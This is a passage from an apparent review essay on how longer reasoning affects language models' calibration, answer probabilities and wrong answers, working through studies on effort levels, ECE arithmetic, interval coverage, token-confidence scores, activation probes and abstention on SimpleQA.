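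None of this shows that writing more changes a model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship between trace length and confidence across models. Blocking some confidence-related phrases shortened traces considerably, but traces of similar length had similar confidence with or without the blocking. *U-Space* tested length more directly by keeping the question and answer fixed and padding the trace with text that shouldn't affect certainty. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how each score combined values across the trace. A score can therefore change with length even when the case for the answer stays the same.

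### One model at three effort levels

Mei and colleagues directly tested stated confidence in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. OpenAI offers these levels as settings for o3-mini. For Claude, the researchers estimated how many tokens each level involved and set thinking budgets to match. Their main results are averages over the two models.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose 10.8 points from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell 5.5 points. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, the hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more.

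Confidence probably rose on GPQA as well. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points, so ECE would have fallen by the same amount if confidence had not changed. ECE fell by only about half that, so average confidence presumably rose by around 5 points. The models would then be better calibrated because their accuracy rose faster than their confidence, not because they became more cautious.

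Mei and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but in the body of the paper they report that deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average. They kept both statements in the version published in March 2026.

Two of their results do support the abstract. With all the benchmarks pooled, the models stated 90% to 95% confidence in more answers at high effort, and a smaller share of those answers was right. On questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

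ECE has a simple meaning on questions that are always wrong. Accuracy is zero in every bin, so the formula becomes:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |0 − confidenceₘ| = average confidence

o3-mini's average confidence rose by 7 points on the questions it always got wrong. This is a problem because users most need a warning when an answer is wrong. But it doesn't show that calibration got worse overall, because this group excludes every question that extra thinking helped the model get right. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 85% to 90% on every question while its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. The overall gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 20, but its ECE on the always-wrong questions grows from 0.85 to 0.90.

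Mei and colleagues suggest that more reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought, and compare this to people, who tend to become more confident when they have more time to think, even if their answers stay the same. In the published version, they add that the model's token probabilities concentrate on the most likely path. This may be right, but their experiment used only stated confidence, so they couldn't test it.

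By contrast, Podolak and Verma found that R1-Distill became less confident in its wrong answers once it had a few hundred tokens to reason. But they started from no reasoning, whereas the models in the other experiment were already reasoning at low effort. It's plausible that a model becomes less confident when it first writes down alternatives and more confident again as it argues for one of them, but neither experiment followed a model through both stages.

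### Guessing how sure the experts were

The most quoted evidence that longer thinking harms calibration comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They varied the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They gave the model statements from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and asked it to guess whether the panel had labeled each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They also asked it to guess the cancer-risk categories that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) assigns to chemicals and other exposures.

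Without thinking, the model guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a thinking budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. On the cancer categories, turning on thinking immediately reduced accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and the largest budget gave 62.2%. The test set had only 300 climate statements, so each climate percentage has a margin of error of more than 5 points, and the early gain could easily be chance.

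To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues converted the climate labels to numbers from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and compared the model's average with the experts' average. The model's labels were 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. For cancer risk, the excess grew from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Both increases happened within the first 2% of the budget range, so they are better evidence about the effect of turning thinking on than about the effect of thinking for a long time.

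The scores also don't measure the model's confidence in its own answers. The model scores as unconfident when it answers "low confidence" and as very confident when it answers "very high", however sure it is that the IPCC gave the statement that rating. The experiment found that Gemini, after some thinking, judged the science to be more settled than the scientists did. That is a worrying bias in a model that answers questions about health and climate, but a model could have it even if its stated confidence in its own answers were perfectly calibrated.

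Reasoning may also be of little help on this task, which seems to depend more on knowing how the IPCC phrases things than on careful thought. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 climate statements at once, it wrote a short program that chose labels from words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program got 40.7% right, only a percentage point less than Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. A small classifier trained on other IPCC statements got 53.7%, more than any language model without search.

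With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy jumped to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. However, the test statements come from public reports that print the confidence label in brackets after each sentence, so a search for the sentence may find the label. The jump might therefore be a poor guide to how search affects a model that has to weigh the evidence itself.

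### Asking for a range

A model can also state its confidence as a range, with a narrower range expressing more certainty. Researchers can then check how often the true value falls inside. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three effort levels. Bayesian elicitation usually means interviewing experts to turn their knowledge into probabilities, but here the models took the experts' place. They estimated 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs, and gave a 95% interval for each.

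The models' intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. With more effort, the models expressed more uncertainty by giving wider intervals relative to their estimates (p = 0.001), but effort had no clear effect across the pooled models on how often the intervals contained the true value (p = 0.25). Two models without reasoning were about as overconfident as the rest.

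The very low coverage may partly come from the wording of the questions. One question asks for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with "a 95% confidence interval". A model could read this as a request for the margin of error of a large survey, which would be small, rather than for its own uncertainty about the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting questions, where its 90% ranges contained the correct answer 65% to 73% of the time.

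The accuracy results show how a budget experiment can go wrong even when the researchers set the effort level themselves. The models didn't answer every question, and some models answered many more at high effort than at low.

| | Invalid replies, low effort | Invalid replies, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
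| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0.0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |

On almost nine in ten questions at low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its 2,000-token budget before answering. The few it did answer were probably easy, which may be why its error appears to be four times higher with more thinking. Gemini 3 Pro's figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. Opus 4.5 answered nearly everything at every level, and its error hardly changed. GPT-5.2's error fell by almost half, mostly between low and medium effort. Missing answers could also have a milder effect on the results of the experiment by Mei and colleagues, because their models failed to give a usable answer more often at high effort, especially on science questions.

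Hobor and colleagues could correct the coverage by widening each model's intervals, using questions with known answers to work out how much. They describe the necessary widening as a factor of 2 to 5, but their formula extends the new interval by that multiple of the old interval's full width on each side of the estimate, making it 4 to 10 times as wide.

They also let some models search the web, on 25 questions per dataset. Search made the estimates worse overall (p = 0.009). Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, while GPT-5.2 may have improved. The researchers had computed the statistics the models had to estimate from raw data, so that the answers would not appear word for word in published sources. The experiment is small, but it strengthens the suspicion that the 89.3% on climate labels came from finding the labels.

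The effort test by Qin and Andriushchenko gives a more favourable picture. They scored coverage together with a measure that also penalizes wide ranges, since a model could cover everything by giving a range from zero to infinity. For a range from l to u and a true value y, the interval score is:

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the range, or 0 if y is inside)

For 90% ranges, α is 0.1, so each miss adds a penalty of 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the range. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the formula to logarithms so that forecasts in the millions didn't dominate the average over questions. Lower scores are better. Each cell gives coverage, then the interval score.

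| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% / 7.45 | 69.7% / 7.05 | 72.6% / 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% / 8.35 | 71.4% / 8.12 | 72.7% / 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% / 8.62 | not offered | 65.0% / 8.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% / 7.43 | 78.4% / 6.97 | 76.0% / 7.42 |

Opus 4.5's coverage rose by 7 points, too much to be chance on 1,000 questions. Its interval score also improved, so it wasn't just giving wider ranges. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, but the differences between its effort levels are small enough to be noise. All four models were still overconfident at every effort level. Some of the gains could also come from reading more, since a model that can search may look up more articles at higher effort.

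### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

A model can also become more overconfident without any rise in confidence, if longer thinking makes its answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers looked for tasks where longer thinking has this effect on answers. One set consists of simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics added as a distraction. The researchers ran a "controlled" version, in which they prompted each model to use a particular amount of reasoning, and a "natural" version, in which they let the length of the reasoning vary without prompting for it.

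Claude models got worse with longer reasoning in both the controlled and natural versions, particularly when a question had several distractions. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini stayed almost perfect at every length. All the open-weight models got worse in the natural version, DeepSeek R1 most of all. When the distraction was Python code, OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning in the controlled version, but they were still less accurate than Claude Opus 4 was after its decline.

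The natural version relies on the length each trace happened to have, so confusion could explain both the longer traces and the wrong answers. The controlled version is less vulnerable to this problem, but still has it if accuracy is plotted against the tokens a model actually wrote, because a confused model can write more than usual under the same instruction. Claude's decline in both versions makes it more likely that length itself causes some of the decline. For R1, the evidence from the natural version is weaker.

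Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that extra tokens improve accuracy less and less at higher budgets, and that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning previously correct answers. This association could arise because confusion makes a model both reason longer and abandon correct answers. These accuracy results matter for calibration because a model that becomes less accurate has to lower its confidence to stay as well calibrated, but they don't show whether it does.

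Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that confidence outpaces accuracy once the reasoning budget passes some threshold. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with no reasoning and with budgets of roughly 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. But expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as the budget grew, while they also report an overconfidence gap above 0.25 at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than the overconfidence gap on the same answers, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or come from different answers. Given this inconsistency, and because only 574 of their 1,368 requests produced a valid response, the experiment doesn't support a conclusion in either direction.

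### Where accuracy stops improving

Most of the models in these budget experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and there is less evidence on models released in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall calibration on video questions barely changed with a smaller thinking budget (see the previous section). *Beyond Calibration* tested the calibration of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem, but not at different budgets. Calibration changed less on TriviaQA than on problems that take several steps. Claude was worse calibrated after solving logic questions, which shows that newer models can still gain unwarranted confidence from working through a problem.

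In the budget experiments, calibration generally improved where thinking raised accuracy and worsened where accuracy had stalled. GPQA and SimpleQA show this most clearly, because the same two models improved on one and got worse on the other. The climate and cancer results fit the pattern loosely, since accuracy rose little or fell while the model's labels drifted upwards, but that drift isn't a rise in the model's confidence in its own answers.

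For an overconfident model, much of this is arithmetic:

change in overconfidence gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

If longer thinking adds 5 points to an overconfident model's stated confidence on every question, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks where accuracy rises by 10 points and grows where it rises by 1. This can happen even if the model reasons the same way about both kinds of question, because its confidence rises equally whether the extra thinking helps a lot or a little.

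The pattern has exceptions. The intervals that Hobor and colleagues collected widened with effort, even though accuracy showed no overall trend. R1-Distill became much better at ranking its factual answers after a short trace that barely changed its accuracy. Thinking can therefore help a model recognize doubtful answers even when it can't correct them, at least compared with not thinking at all and when the prompt asks it to watch its confidence.

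## Why do answer probabilities rise after reasoning, whether or not the answer is right?

After a model writes a reasoning trace, the probability it gives its answer mostly measures how clearly the trace leads to that answer. If the trace firmly supports a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a high probability, just as it does for a right answer after a sound trace.

Suppose a model writes ten traces for one question. Six end in answer A and four in answer B. After each trace, the model gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Anyone who looks at a single trace sees 0.99, but the model answers A only about 60% of the time. The law of total probability connects the two figures:

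P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

The sum covers every trace the model could write. If the ten traces are representative:

P(A | question) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

The probability of B is 0.402. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats the reasoning trace as a hidden step between question and answer. No one can sum over all possible traces, so *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) estimates the sum by sampling some traces and averaging the answer's probability across them.

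Both 0.99 and 0.598 are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that the model writes A after this particular trace, and the second is the chance that it would answer A if it started again. Neither is the chance that A is right, since all ten traces could contain the same mistake. But 0.598 shows that the model could easily have given a different answer.

The probability of A can't rise when averaged over all the traces. It is 0.99 after six traces and 0.01 after the other four, so its average is 0.598, the same as before reasoning. Researchers see a rise because they measure the probability of whichever answer each trace ends in. That probability rises from 0.598 to 0.99 in the six traces that end in A, and from 0.402 to 0.99 in the four that end in B. At most one of the two answers is right, so at least four of the ten increases are for a wrong answer.

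Measured as entropy, the model's uncertainty about its answer is 0.97 bits before it writes a reasoning trace and 0.08 bits afterwards. The other 0.89 bits come from which trace it happens to write, and a score computed at the end of one trace leaves them out.

In practice, experiments usually compare an answer's probability after a reasoning trace with its probability when the model answers immediately. A model forced to answer at once may behave differently from one that reasons, so the immediate probability need not equal the post-reasoning probability averaged over traces.

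### The answer is already in the text

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the words in the reasoning trace matter in models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The researchers replaced each trace with traces of similar length that the model had written for other questions, and the average probability of the original answer fell in every model. The extra computation alone therefore can't explain the high probabilities, although substituting a trace about a different question is a drastic change.

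Michael and colleagues ran into the same effect when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, as they had preregistered. If the model had written in its reasoning that the answer should be C, the probability of C as the final answer was heavily biased, so they saw a problem with using that probability to measure overconfidence.

A number can gain probability from a trace that doesn't support it as the answer. *TrAC* (2026) gives the example of a trace that ends "x - 2 = 8", after which the model answers 8. The correct answer is 10, but 8 may get a high probability because it has just appeared in the text. TrAC asks for the final answer again after the finished trace and checks whether the two answers match. This can catch a mistake made in going from the trace to the answer, but if the trace itself is wrong, the two answers can match and both be wrong.

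### Vision-language models with and without reasoning

The most direct study of the problem is by Welch and colleagues, who tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared four open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with and without a prompt to reason first, and also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The questions came from OK-VQA (general knowledge), MathVista (visual mathematics), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exams) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds). They included the pet photographs as a control, because naming a breed should need little reasoning.

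Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. To compute it, they discard answers in order, starting with the least confident, and plot the error rate as they go. A good confidence score removes wrong answers early, so the error rate falls quickly. PRR compares this curve with the result of discarding answers at random and with a perfect ordering:

PRR = (area between the score's curve and the random curve) / (area between the perfect curve and the random curve)

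A negative score means the ordering is worse than random. PRR is largely independent of accuracy because the perfect curve depends on how many answers are wrong.

These are the PRR scores for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and with a reasoning prompt, and for the reasoning model from the same family:

| | Answer probability: no reasoning | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning model | Agreement rate: no reasoning | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning model |
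|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

With a reasoning prompt, the PRR of answer probability fell for all four models on all four datasets. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 13 of the 16 model-dataset pairs.

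Reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, and some of the drop in PRR there may have occurred because it corrected the easy mistakes and left only the errors that are hard to spot. That would make any confidence score look worse, even if nothing was wrong with the score. But on OK-VQA, reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 55.9% to 52.1%, and PRR still fell by more than half.

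Welch and colleagues argue that the model settles on a conclusion in its reasoning trace before it writes its answer, which they call implicit answer conditioning. They stopped Qwen3-VL-8B's MathVista traces at successive points and measured the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. Compared with its value when the model answered immediately, that probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

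If every answer's probability rose by the same amount, the order of the scores would stay the same. The ranking gets worse, so the increases must differ between individual answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, even though right and wrong answers rise equally on average. Probabilities also can't go above 1, so right and wrong answers end up close together near the top, where small and fairly arbitrary differences determine their order.

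Agreement between samples held up better. With a reasoning prompt, its PRR rose in all 12 combinations of model and dataset outside Oxford-IIIT Pet. On the pet photographs, its PRR fell for all four models, including the drop from 0.525 to 0.264 for Qwen3-VL-8B, although Welch and colleagues call agreement robust under reasoning. Its ECE improved there, so agreement became better calibrated but worse at identifying mistakes. The probability of "yes" when the model judged its own answer gave mixed results. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its PRR rose from 0.473 to 0.557 on MathVista and fell from 0.709 to 0.314 on the pet photographs.

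### Hiding the answer

If mentioning the answer in the trace inflates its probability, hiding those mentions should reverse some of the increase. Welch and colleagues tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its final answer while reasoning. They masked every exact mention in the trace and measured the answer's probability again. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

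| | PRR on OK-VQA | PRR on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the trace restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality. The model gave the same answers with and without the masks, so a change in accuracy can't explain the gain. This is the study's best evidence because the experimenters changed the trace themselves instead of relying on naturally occurring differences.

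The MathVista result is less clear. Hiding random tokens made ranking worse than leaving the trace intact, probably because mathematical working stops making sense when parts are missing. Compared with hiding random tokens, hiding the answer helped almost as much as it did on OK-VQA, but PRR stayed far below 0.522. A line of working such as "x - 2 = 8" determines the answer without containing it, so hiding exact mentions of the answer can remove only part of the effect.

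The length of the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the rise. After controlling for whether the answer was right, Welch and colleagues found that confidence was lower after longer reasoning traces on every measure. Harder questions could produce both longer traces and lower confidence, but if length itself raised the probabilities, we would expect the opposite pattern. However, answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

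In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B had to reason and answer again several times in one conversation, on 200 MathVista questions. The probability of its answer rose almost to 1 after a single round and stayed there. By then the input included the model's previous answer, which makes this an extreme case of the same effect.

### How much of this holds for text-only models?

Answer probability is a fairly good confidence measure in text-only models too when they answer without reasoning. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 measures on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answered immediately. The probability of the whole answer ranked just behind two measures based on agreement between samples.

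Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven text-only models, including GPT-4o, more than 15,000 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Wrong answers usually start with lower probabilities, so they have more room to rise.

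Across all questions, ECE rose in five of the seven models. It fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, presumably because their accuracy rose enough to offset the extra confidence. Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on these questions is the same both times, so any change in ECE must come from a change in confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o.

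One of their examples doesn't fit neatly with implicit answer conditioning. A model had to say which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model called bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, a symptom, but it then chose bradycardia, which was correct. The probability of that choice was still about 10 points higher than when the model answered directly. Something other than a clear conclusion in the trace must have raised it, though this is a single case. In another example, the model reasoned coherently but mistakenly and gave a wrong option a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning, so the probabilities still contained some information about correctness.

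Fu and colleagues did not measure how well answer probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, but Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) did, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. On MMLU, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 54.6% to 77.4%, but lowered the AUROC of its answer probability from 0.718 to 0.642. AUROC also fell on the other two multiple-choice sets, and on all three for Llama 3.1 8B. With reasoning, R1-Distill was more certain of its options than Llama, as measured by entropy, even though it made more mistakes.

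In these results, unlike the OK-VQA result, large gains in accuracy may have left only the errors that are hard to spot. R1-Distill also isn't meant to answer without reasoning, so its starting point is unusual. Cheng and colleagues report 91.6% on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning, which is implausibly high for that model, so their exact figures need caution.

It therefore seems well established that text-only models also give their wrong answers higher probability after reasoning, at least when the reasoning is short and prompted. There is less evidence that ranking gets worse. Neither text-only study masked the answer in the reasoning trace, so the evidence for the cause comes mainly from studies with images.

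### Looking for doubt earlier in the trace

If the model resolves most of its uncertainty while reasoning, a score computed on the final answer will miss that uncertainty. An alternative is to measure how certain the model was of each token along the way. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scored token confidence across whole responses. In five models that reason before answering, this score had a modest positive correlation with accuracy (0.20 to 0.37) and a negative correlation with response length (−0.23 to −0.42).

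In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) kept more detail. At every token, they computed three kinds of uncertainty about the next token and the same three about the eventual answer. They summarized each of these six series by its average early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer was right.

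On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the classifier's AUROC reached 0.807 for the best of five models. With only the first 300 tokens, it was as high as 0.801. Uncertainty about the next token contributed more than uncertainty about the answer, as expected if the answer's probability mostly reflects which answer the trace is heading toward. But on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC was close to chance, at 0.519 for Qwen2.5 and 0.550 for Llama 3.2. All the models were small (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). Each generated only one trace per question, so the classifier may have been detecting hard questions as much as bad reasoning.

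*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests DeepConf, a method that averages token confidence over stretches of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest average, so that low-scoring traces can be left out of a vote. Mallappa removed the effect of difficulty by sampling 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems and comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem.

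| AUROC within the same problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's score, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking traces by length alone did at least as well as DeepConf's score, and once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. This is partly because a longer trace has more chances to include a run of tokens with low average confidence. Within long MATH-500 traces, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. With the same tokens in random order, it fell by only 0.15, so slow drifts in confidence account for most of the drop.

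Token confidence still carries a little information about whether an answer is right. It fluctuated slightly more rapidly from token to token in wrong traces, and after correction for length this difference still separated wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks. Confidence also fell sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip looked the same in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces contained more of these words. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. DeepConf's published gains come from much larger models on harder problems, where the result could be different.

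High token confidence doesn't reliably identify good reasoning either. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to grade reasoning traces from nine open models. Narrowing the selection from the most confident half of the traces to the most confident tenth raised average quality from 85.7 to 88.5 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but lowered it from 81.5 to 69.7 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces still had right answers 79.3% of the time, despite their poorer reasoning.

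### Can a probe tell that the answer is wrong?

The model's activations might indicate uncertainty that its token probabilities don't show. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on activations after the first few reasoning tokens and found they could already predict whether the final answer would be right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes could predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it, and the predictions became more accurate as the model approached the answer.

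The word "know" in that title is too strong if the probes are only detecting hard questions or visible features of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) checked both explanations in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 reasoning tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

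Difficulty was only part of the explanation. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though in only 73 pairs. A second language model did about as well from the text alone, so much of the signal was visible in the words. An earlier version of the experiment was supposed to test the model's activations before it answered, but Kirin found that in 56% of the responses, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in the text that the probe covered.

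Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a text classifier on mathematics traces from two Qwen3 reasoning models. The classifier used eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 on both models. The classifier's was 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The improvement was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the threshold for evidence that the probe was using information from the activations.

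They then examined how the wrong traces had failed. From many points along each trace, they had the model write several new continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer. In some traces, the model could recover until a particular step, after which almost every continuation failed. For the 8B model, the probe gave 81% of these traces at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable to the end. The probe was therefore less likely to flag a wrong trace when the model could no longer recover, which is also when one would expect the answer's own probability to be misleadingly high.

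But when Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same activations, with different labels and a different training procedure, it gave the unrecoverable traces lower scores than the recoverable ones. So the earlier result isn't a fixed property of the activations, and better probes may be possible, but a probe's score means little unless we know how the probe was trained.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why correctness may be so hard to detect in a model's activations. Its probe improved on text features by about 3 percentage points at most when predicting whether an answer was right, but by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would decline or make something up. The computation that leads a model to decline must be somewhere in its activations, whereas whether an answer is right also depends on the world. A model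 that is about to write 2005 as the year of John Mylopoulos's fellowship must somehow represent 2005, but it need not represent that the year is wrong.

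## Can longer thinking help when the model does not know the fact?

Longer thinking can help a model recall a fact it learned in training but can't produce straight away. It can't supply a fact the model never learned. When the fact is missing, several models answer more often when given a larger thinking budget, and most of the extra answers are wrong.

The main evidence comes from the study that included the John Mylopoulos question. Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models factual questions at two to five levels of thinking, without a search tool. The questions came from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (questions like those people type into a search engine) and FRAMES, which requires combining several facts, such as the year Picasso died and the Pink Floyd album of that year. The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more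 than 80% of questions when told this, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two.

Accuracy barely changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but got about the same share of questions right on all three sets. The share of all questions answered incorrectly often rose. On SimpleQA it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

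Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers when they thought longer. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8.0 on FACTS Parametric, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA when the researchers extended its traces with "Wait". Better recall explains little of this. Of the SimpleQA mistakes that Grok-3 mini avoided by thinking longer, it avoided 93.1% by declining to answer. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%.

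The models that got worse did so mostly by answering questions they had declined when thinking less. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. A high share is partly to be expected, because a new wrong answer can only replace a right answer or an "I don't know", and a small model has few right answers on SimpleQA to lose. The 25-point rise is better evidence that longer thinking made this model more willing to answer.

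### How often a model answers, and how often its answers are wrong

The share of questions a model gets wrong is the product of two rates:

P(wrong) = P(answers) × P(wrong | answers)

Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 20 of them (50%) wrong. After thinking longer, it answers 70 and gets 49 of them (70%) wrong. Its correct answers rise from 20 to 21, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show a small improvement.

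Zhao and colleagues also compared models with thinking off (or at GPT-5's "minimal" setting) and with a short amount of thinking. The two rates can be calculated from the right and wrong answers they report on SimpleQA. Each cell gives the figure without thinking, then with it.

| | Right | Wrong | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% / 41.4% | 24.5% / 14.9% | 44.6% / 56.3% | 54.9% / 26.5% |
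| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% / 22.1% | 82.4% / 40.6% | 97.4% / 62.7% | 84.6% / 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 41.7% / 70.5% | 69.8% / 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 46.3% | 60.5% / 72.2% | 62.0% / 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 80.9% / 33.3% | 95.3% / 90.1% |

GPT-5 answered more questions but made fewer mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far more questions at almost the same error rate, so its right and wrong answers both increased. Qwen3-8B recalled nothing new but became much more cautious.

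The researchers followed GPT-5 mini further than the other models. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 82.4% without thinking to 40.6% with about 300 tokens of thinking, then rose above 55% with about 3,300. Earlier experiments on stated confidence hinted that a model might become more doubtful when it starts to reason and more certain again as it continues. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers followed a similar pattern, but they show how often it answered wrongly, not how confident it said it was.

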